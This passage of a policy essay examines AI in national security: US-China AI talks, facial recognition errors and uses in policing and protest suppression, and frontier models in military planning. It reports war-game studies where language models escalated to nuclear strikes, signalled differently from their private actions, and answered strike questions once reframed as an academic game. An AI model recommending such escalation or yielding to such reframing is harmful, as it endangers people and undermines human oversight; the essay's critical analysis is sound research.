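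The claim also exaggerates what better technology can do in most wars. The United States was far richer and better armed than the Taliban, but it left Afghanistan in 2021 because it was not willing to bear the burden of war indefinitely for the result it wanted. An advantage in AI would reduce that burden but would not give a country a political aim worth fighting for. Aschenbrenner could reply that a large enough advantage would make the burden negligible, but that reply assumes the decisive lead he describes and does not apply to the smaller leads that exist today.

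### What rivals have in common

Critics of the race usually recommend cooperation on dangers that threaten both sides. If an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in California, hospitals in Shanghai may be as exposed as those in San Francisco. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a criminal group to have a model that can shut down a payment system. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on a shared danger in 1963, when they set up a hotline without trusting each other or ending their arms race.

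The two objections are partly at odds. The case for cooperation is strongest if losing control of AI is a serious danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. They could still support cooperation against criminals, but someone who accepts their whole argument has much less reason to seek special arrangements with rival powers.

The United States and China have begun a modest test of the cooperative approach. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks. At the end of Xi's visit, they agreed to continue it and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and China's State Council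 refers to AI. Both governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

Neither statement defines an incident. Before the summit, Bessent mentioned out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). On 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China has publicly emphasized keeping AI under human control.

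Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. An agent breaking into websites in the other country would likely qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital.

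A government that alerts another to a runaway agent also reveals what its models can do, and the recipient may suspect that the "accident" was an attack. Even when a channel for such alerts exists, the other government may not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Progress since September has been slow. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks, while Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global rules that might stifle the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*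 (2026) reports that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also reports that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The agreement Bessent described covers far more than the 2024 one, but it is unclear whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

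UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the agreed date for the next round of the US-China AI dialogue, with preparations running through the trade talks. This gives the dialogue access to senior officials, since Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round, but it also ties the dialogue to tariffs. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a dispute over soybeans or chips could end the safety talks too.

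### Would states be afraid anyway?

Defenders of a security approach have a strong counterargument. States can't read each other's intentions, and a government that guesses wrong may not be able to recover, so it has to respond to what a rival could do. Political scientists call the result a security dilemma, in which each side arms to feel safer and makes the other feel less safe by doing so. If frontier AI can break into power grids, Chinese and American planners will worry about it even if every politician calls it a normal technology.

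Events in November support this answer, since friendlier language had not changed what either side did about chips. On 16 November, three days before the friendly meeting in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent told CNBC that cooperation on military safeguards would not interfere with competition, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports his view that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

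So the answer refutes the view that a change of vocabulary would end the rivalry, and the view that a government should ignore models that can hack because the word "security" has a bad history.

The argument that fear makes an AI race inevitable begs the question when its defenders treat the amount of fear as fixed. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is severe when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell the two apart, and mild when defence is easier and the two can be distinguished. Governments can affect both conditions. Spending money on repairing software makes attack harder without threatening anyone, while a secret project to build a decisive cyberweapon makes attack easier and threatens rivals. If leaders then cite the other side's alarm as proof that the race was inevitable, they are citing a fear they helped to create.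 The standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which governments threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, has the same weakness because it depends on each government believing that its rival's success would be fatal.

The answer also does not specify what a state should fear. A model's ability to break into a power grid unaided is a reason for concern in any country, while a cheap Chinese model that writes good marketing copy is a commercial problem. Ogles treated both as national security matters in one five-minute speech, and a government that does the same may restrict the marketing model because it fears the one that can attack a grid.

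## What facial recognition shows about state use of AI

Facial recognition appears on almost every list of AI's security uses, and there is better evidence about it than about most others. A US government laboratory tests its accuracy, courts in Britain and the United States have ruled on its use, and economists have measured its effect on protest in China. This makes it a good test of the argument from breadth, which groups many such uses together.

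### How a face search works

A facial recognition program uses a neural network to turn a photograph of a face into a vector, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to give more similar vectors for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, a typical program multiplies their vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, with vectors of two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) score 0.6. If the operator has set a threshold of 0.9, the program reports a match only for the first pair.

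A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American laboratory that tests these programs, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that a score is not a probability. A score of 0.96 does not mean a 96 percent chance that the police have the right person.

Searching a larger collection of photos creates more chances for error. NIST's default setting for comparing pairs of photos allows one false match in a million comparisons. At that setting, an algorithm near the middle of the rankings failed to match 1.08 percent of pairs that showed the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

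Suppose police search a collection of a million faces with the same error rates. Each search will produce one wrong match on average (1,000,000 × 0.000001), and about 63 percent of searches will produce at least one. If the police run 1,000 searches and the person they want is in the collection half the time, they will get about 495 correct matches and 1,000 wrong ones, so any given match is about twice as likely to be wrong as right. A threshold that allows only one false match in 100 million comparisons would cut the wrong matches to about 10, but the program would also miss more of the people it should find.

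Investigators often use no threshold. Patrick Grother of NIST contrasts systems that act on their own results with systems that give a human reviewer a ranked list of, say, eight candidates. Such a list always has someone at the top, even when the person they are looking for is not in the collection.

### How accurate is it?

The best facial recognition programs rarely fail on good photographs. In February 2023 the French company Idemia reached 99.88 percent accuracy in NIST's test on 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had again come first in NIST's mugshot tests, and that its new entry made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa and border photos. These results come from tests run by NIST, though the company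 chose which ones to advertise.

However, the errors affect some groups more than others. NIST searched a collection of about 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. In one example, East Asian women were about 200 times as likely as East European women to get a false match. Another example had a 19-fold gap between West African and East European women. With the most even algorithm in the examples, the gap was threefold.

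NIST cautions that these figures apply only to this collection. It held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the program more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another, but this difference is far too small to explain a 200-fold gap. It cannot explain the West African figure at all, because the collection held fewer than half as many West African women as East European women. The searches also used visa-style photographs with good lighting and no glasses. A frame from a street camera usually gives a program much less usable information.

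### Police, borders and war

London's Metropolitan Police park camera vans in busy places and compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In February 2024 the system flagged Shaun Thompson, who had just finished a shift with a charity that discourages teenagers from carrying knives. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that the system had confused him with his brother, who was wanted for a serious assault on Thompson himself. Officers held Thompson for about 30 minutes and tried to take his fingerprints. He says his bank cards and passport did not convince them that the system was wrong, although Ball reports that photos of the passport eventually did.

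Such errors seem to be rare in London. The police say their cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in 2025 and raised 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Checking 3 million faces against a hypothetical watchlist of 10,000 people would take 30 billion comparisons, and a false-match rate of one in a million would produce 30,000 false alerts, so the police must be using a much stricter threshold. Their figures do not show how many wanted people the cameras missed as a result. *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*, by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that backed Thompson's legal challenge, puts the number of faces at 4.2 million, perhaps because it counts a different period.

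Thompson and the group's director lost their case in the High Court in April 2026. The judges found that the force's policy had enough limits to stop officers acting on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. They did not clear the system of racial bias, which the claimants' lawyers had only "faintly asserted", and said a properly evidenced challenge might succeed.

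The case had some effect before the claimants lost it. The police paid Thompson a settlement, and in September 2024 they stopped adding people to watchlists only because they were victims or associates of someone else on the list. But as Ball points out, Parliament has never passed a law specifically on facial recognition, so the police set these limits themselves. The government has promised a legal framework. Meanwhile, it is paying for 40 more camera vans, and 100 London officers are trying out facial recognition on their phones, according to *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), an issue of Crow's Nest's surveillance newsletter.

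Police can arrest the wrong person when they treat a facial recognition match as proof. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against a detective to continue. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, under the department's own policy a match was already only a lead. The detective could still win at trial.

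The same month, Hong Kong's police announced that they would connect facial recognition to the city's CCTV network, with a target of 60,000 cameras by 2028. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) reports that an inspector must approve each search and that the police will keep data for up to 180 days. An inspector is a much weaker check than a judge because the officers who want the search are the inspector's colleagues.

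Border agencies use facial recognition on a larger scale. Since October 2025, the European Union's Entry/Exit System has recorded the faces and fingerprints of most short-term visitors from outside the EU. Since December 2025, a US rule has let officers photograph every foreigner who enters or leaves the country. Errors are easier to catch at a passport desk than in the street, because travellers look straight at the camera and carry a document that an officer can check. American immigration agents also scan faces away from the border with a phone app, Mobile Fortify. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had given two different wrong names for one detained woman.

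In March 2022, during its war with Russia, Ukraine started using the American company Clearview AI's facial recognition program, which searches billions of photos taken from the internet, to identify people, including dead Russian soldiers. Israeli officers told The New York Times in 2024 that their army was using facial recognition in Gaza, and that the technology had sometimes wrongly identified civilians as wanted Hamas militants. At a military checkpoint, a wrong match can lead to interrogation or worse, and the person has little chance of suing.

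### Europe's ban and its exemption

The EU's AI Act (2024) is stricter than British policy. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A country must pass its own law before using these exceptions, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

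Grievous bodily injury is on the EU's list of crimes, so even under EU rules a police force could probably have looked for Thompson's brother with a judge's permission, and might have made the same mistake. It would have had much more trouble justifying a van that checks every passer-by against a long and varied watchlist. The EU's rules are looser for searches of recorded video.

The Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries. The same camera and software can therefore be subject to the ban when the police are looking for a robber and exempt when an intelligence service is looking for a spy. The Act applies again if the service lets the police use its system for ordinary crime, though outsiders may find it hard to tell when that happens. National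 constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but secrecy makes them hard to invoke. This illustrates the worry about securitisation, because calling a task national security removes a specific legal protection.

### Protest in China

Most of the legal disputes are about mistakes or loose rules. Even a system that made no mistakes would help a government control its opponents, and the best evidence of this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with about three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial recognition firms. Police and other public security bodies had signed about 28,000 of the contracts. One of these, for a city police force in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

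Police in China bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. A fast-growing city might have more of both, so this alone does not show that the unrest caused the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home and has no obvious connection with police budgets, so weather makes the timing of unrest partly accidental. They used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Purchases rose after this unrest too. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the simple comparison and by 0.35 to 0.38 in the weather-based one.

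Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases worked by measuring how much weather that favours protest raised unrest in different places. The effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller where the police had previously bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, and half as large where they had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect.

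The firms also benefited, and state spending on repression seems to have funded some commercial innovation. A firm produced about ten more software products, a 49 percent increase, within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, and roughly half of these were for commercial customers. These firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract in such a place came from another public body.

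The evidence that police purchases led to innovation is stronger than the evidence that they reduced protest. Unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition a police force owns is not accidental, and a force that buys a lot may also be better at repression in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several alternatives, including earlier unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders, and none explained the result. But in two of their four main versions of the test, the result was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. They do not claim that facial recognition is the main reason for China's political stability. Because they studied only one branch of AI, they also cannot say whether its growth drew talent away from other branches.

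### Exports

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, ahead of the United States with 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports had no such bias.

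Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18 import deals each for facial recognition technology, and the other countries averaged between 8 and 9. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than would be expected from their purchases of other advanced technology, and they were especially likely to buy it from China in years of domestic unrest.

Their elections also tended to become less fair in those years. Beraja and colleagues suggest that China may be exporting its surveillance state, but a government already cracking down may both buy cameras and harass the opposition, without either causing the other. The count relies on deals that companies announced and includes sales to private firms and uses such as bridge security. It therefore supports concern about where the technology goes more strongly than claims about its effects there.

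### Do these risks justify controls on frontier models?

Facial recognition does fairly well on two parts of Ding and Dafoe's test. It is useful to police and armies, and it creates a clear externality, because a police force that makes a wrong arrest bears little of the harm. It does worse on the third part, nationalization, because rivals can get the technology too. More than 350 algorithms have entered NIST's one-to-one tests, and the most accurate include Chinese, American, Slovak and Kazakh products. Beraja and colleagues counted export deals by firms in 36 countries. A government without a leading AI industry can still buy an excellent face search system. Such wide availability is a good reason for parliaments to regulate police use of the technology, but not for countries to race each other for it.

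Facial recognition is an even weaker argument for controlling frontier models. London's police use NeoFace, a specialised program from the Japanese company NEC that does not depend on chatbots. The Chinese contracts in the protest study date from 2013 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A rule that officers must check a match before acting on it might have helped both Thompson and Osorio, but a licence for the next Claude or GPT would not have. People who cite facial recognition as proof that "AI" is a security matter, and then propose limits on the most capable general models, are treating two different kinds of system as one.

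### What frontier models add

Frontier models could also aid surveillance by doing the work that follows a facial recognition match. Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers the following year, but a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. People still had to review the results. A general model can read case notes, travel records, messages and social media posts in many languages, identify which ones concern the same person, and summarize them.

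Suppose a ministry wants a summary of the records on each of a million people, and an analyst needs 20 minutes per person. That is about 333,000 hours of work, or a year for nearly 200 analysts. Few governments would spend that much on people they have no reason to suspect. A model could make such summaries cheap enough to produce routinely. This prospect was behind Anthropic's refusal, in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, to let it use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans.

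There is little evidence that states are already doing this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs and others it labelled "high-risk". This shows that somebody wanted to build such a tool, but not that anyone did. OpenAI can also see only how people use its own products, and a competent security service would run an open-weight model on its own computers.

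The evidence that the models can do the work is better. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to identify online accounts belonging to the same person from what people had written. In their best result, the models found 68 percent of the true pairs, and nine in ten of their answers were correct. The best older method found almost none. The experiments used cases with known answers and people who had posted a lot, so they are a poor guide to how well a ministry would do with messy records on a whole population.

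Searching video in plain language does not require a frontier model. Some models turn both pictures and sentences into vectors, so an officer can type "man with a red rucksack" and the program will find the frames whose vectors are closest to the sentence's. OpenAI released an early one, CLIP, in 2021, and anyone can download it. Frontier models can also answer questions about a sequence of events, such as whether anyone put down a bag and walked away. Most claims about how well these tools work on real street cameras come from companies that sell them.

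Both uses have the same problem as a face search, with fewer safeguards. If a model attaches someone else's record to one person in a hundred, 10,000 out of a million summaries will include a false history. NIST can measure how often a face program confuses two people, and an operator can raise the threshold for a match. No comparable public test exists for models that summarize people's lives, and a fluent summary doesn't come with a score that might lead the reader to doubt it.

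When searches are easier, officials can also abuse them more easily. In November 2026, Crow's Nest reported that officers in three American police departments had misused databases from Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates, to make unauthorised searches or track people for personal reasons. These searches did not need a frontier model. Limits on which records an agency may combine, and logs that an outsider can inspect, would apply to such officers whatever software they used. Local governments make some of the decisions about police surveillance, and by early November at least ten had moved to restrict or drop Flock's cameras, according to Crow's Nest.

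## What frontier models change in military planning and strategy

Much of the work in a military headquarters consists of reading reports and messages, drafting plans, and briefing the commander who chooses between them. A frontier model can help with most of this work, whereas facial recognition can take over only one small part. Armed forces use frontier models mainly in decision-support systems, which analyse information and propose options to a human who decides. The consequences of a mistake depend on the level of the decision.

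| Level | What a model can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work and intelligence analysis | Search, translate and summarise reports; draft documents | Analysts and staff officers, who choose what reaches the commander |
| Targeting and operational planning | Combine reports and sensor data; list possible targets; draft and compare plans | A commander, who approves a strike or a plan |
| Strategic decisions, including nuclear ones | Summarise warnings; suggest options and an enemy's likely reply | A head of government |

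A model's errors can reach senior decision-makers. Suppose a model summarizes a report on the position of enemy troops and leaves out the word "unconfirmed". Planners then treat the position as fact, and a president approves a plan that depends on it. A human made the decision at every level, but nobody who approved the plan had seen the original report.

### Staff work and intelligence

The Pentagon has been fairly open about buying AI for office work. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots. Its AI strategy of January 2026 called for new frontier models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and listed seven priority projects, from office assistants to AI agents for planning battles. These documents are poor evidence of what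 the Pentagon has achieved, because they describe what it wants.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the same push to the intelligence agencies in the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It orders agencies to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers, train their staff and set up shared exchanges for data and models. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the order is also meant to protect models and data centres from foreign theft. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order gives civil liberties only "lip service". The memorandum does forbid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which mostly repeats existing law, but it leaves sensitive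 matters to a classified annex.

The Pentagon is more careful about software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, rules in force since 8 September require its developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Programmers can test such code before anyone depends on it, but intelligence officers have no comparable test for a summary of what an enemy intends. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research that supports using these models in military decision-support systems only as aids to human operators.

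### Targeting and operational planning

The main American system at this level is Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. It puts satellite images, drone video and reports on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. An officer checks them and matches each to an available weapon, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. Palantir later added language models so that users could search reports in plain language and draft options. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on the Maven contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion, and NATO bought its own version that spring.

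Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could do targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison came from exercises rather than combat, and most of the gain predates frontier models. The corps also set a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

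Planners could also use AI to write and compare "courses of action", the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes how such a system might work but notes that problems with explainability, security and robustness still limit its use in critical missions. Explainability matters because a commander who can't find out why the software recommended a plan has little basis for overruling it.

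Claims that frontier models have helped in real operations rest on press reports. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. It is unclear what Claude contributed, and translating an intercepted message is very different from proposing a target. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

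The last human decision comes earlier with autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon defines as weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban these weapons, but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what that phrase means. For example, an officer who sends a drone to destroy any radar in a certain area has made a judgement, but has not seen the target. The June memorandum required a new version of the directive by 3 September, but none seems to have appeared by early December. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will not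 exist for about a year.

### Do people check the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

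The participants were ordinary members of the public, so trained officers may do better. Still, the result suggests that if the AI curriculum the June memorandum orders for security staff is only a short course, it might lead people who distrust the software to trust it too much.

Time pressure probably makes people worse at checking a model's suggestions. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target suggested by Lavender, a program that rated people as likely militants. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that analysts examined each target independently. Lavender was not a frontier model, but switching to a better model would not relieve the time pressure on reviewers.

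### China

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up command and directs large numbers of unmanned weapons. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read 64 articles that Chinese military and defence-industry experts published between 2017 and 2022, and found that many of these experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The June memorandum claims that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The articles show that some Chinese experts see the same problems as their American counterparts, but they do not disprove the memorandum's claim, since officers can write about a risk and still take it.

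Procurement records are better evidence of what the Chinese military is paying for. Cole McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards announced in 2023 and 2024, many of them to companies outside the traditional state defence industry. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a conventional team. The researchers were describing their own product, and its speed doesn't show that its assessments are right. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can't compare such claims with results in combat.

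### What models do in simulated crises

No government is known to let a language model make nuclear decisions, so researchers use war games to study how models might behave. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries, while another model described the consequences of their actions. All five models they tested escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in twelve newer models.

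In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists made little difference to its choices.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out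 nuclear war, and the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. The models never picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

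GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that training to please human raters made the model reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain, but he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

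*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method on a much larger scale, collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and most of those choices were threats. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

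Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a random order. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. Random guessing among five options would do that on about one question in 625, so the models clearly tend toward particular answers. But a military staff that asked the same question twice would often get different recommendations.

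The language a model reasons in can also affect how often it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the same position at the tenth round of an imaginary conflict in which only one side had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

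### Why these games are weak evidence about a real command

The instructions in the games partly determine the behaviour being measured. Payne told the models that one leader was unpredictable and, in some scenarios, that the opportunity "may not come again". A model that then acts unpredictably or seizes the opportunity may be following instructions. It may also recognise that it is in a game and play to win, because its training data includes a great deal of fiction and Cold War strategy in which nuclear weapons are treated as moves in a game.

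The models also played the role of national leader, but in the military uses reported so far, they are used several steps below that level. A real president hears from generals, lawyers, diplomats and allies, and would die in a war started by a bad decision. Several models in Touchent's experiment refused to answer direct questions about launching a strike, and took part only when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. Their choices in the game are therefore a poor guide to how they would answer a worried official.

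Payne compares his results with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but he did not have people play the same game. Human players would also face no real consequences, so they might have used nuclear weapons more freely than real leaders have.

The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues measured is more relevant to real use, because a model that gives different answers to the same question is unreliable whether or not the scenario is realistic. Any army can check its own model for this by asking the same question many times before relying on the answer. The tested models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may be more consistent, but someone would have to measure that.

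### Would better models win wars?

A frontier model can do well in tests and still not give one side a military advantage. One reason is that it may lack the necessary data. Developers train mostly on public text, which contains little about where an enemy's forces are today. The armed forces have that information, but they keep it on separate networks with different levels of secrecy, which is why the June memorandum orders exchanges that work across them. Nobody has data on a modern war between the United States and China, because there has never been one.

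Faster drafting also speeds up only part of an operation. Suppose a plan takes 72 hours from first report to order, and staff spend 24 of them writing. If a model cuts the writing to 2 hours, the plan still takes 50, because staff must wait for intelligence, consult allies and get approval. A headquarters that keeps its old procedures would therefore save less than a third of the time. Ding and Dafoe found the same problem of adoption in the history of electricity.

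Opponents will also adapt. An enemy that knows how Maven finds vehicles can build decoys, and one that knows which commercial model a staff uses can buy access to it and run it thousands of times to see what it tends to recommend. Predictability was a weakness for GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without deadlines, where opponents escalated against it because it had reliably held back. In the games with deadlines, opponents relied on the same reputation for restraint, and GPT-5.2 launched sudden nuclear attacks on them.

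Frontier models are likely to give the largest advantage to a military that has good data and faces a weaker opponent that can't adapt quickly. Finding targets faster could matter a great deal in such a war. It is much less clear that the same tools would decide a war between powers with similar models, though a power without such models might fall behind.

### Decision time and nuclear deterrence

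A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and by the time officers have checked the warning, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide. AI could give the president more time by analysing the warning faster, so the common claim that AI shortens the time for decisions is not always true.

The danger is that governments will use the saved minutes to act sooner. If each side fears that the other's AI will let it strike first, both have a reason to delegate more authority and drop checks that take time. Payne notes a related argument by the scholar James Johnson that shorter deadlines and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that rivals send each other in a crisis.

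In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and knew that the system was new. He saw the raw warning, whereas a fluent summary that combined it with other reports might have hidden both reasons for doubt.

AI could also destabilize deterrence by exposing hidden missiles and submarines, a possibility Aschenbrenner raised. If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each of a country's 100 mobile missiles, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all (0.99^100). A sane government would not start a nuclear war on those odds. But the defender doesn't know the attacker's odds, and might disperse its missiles or prepare to launch them on warning long before a disarming strike became possible.

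Some governments may want less human control. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more believable if an automated system would carry it out, because the leader has less chance to back down. For the same reason, automation would make a false alarm deadlier.

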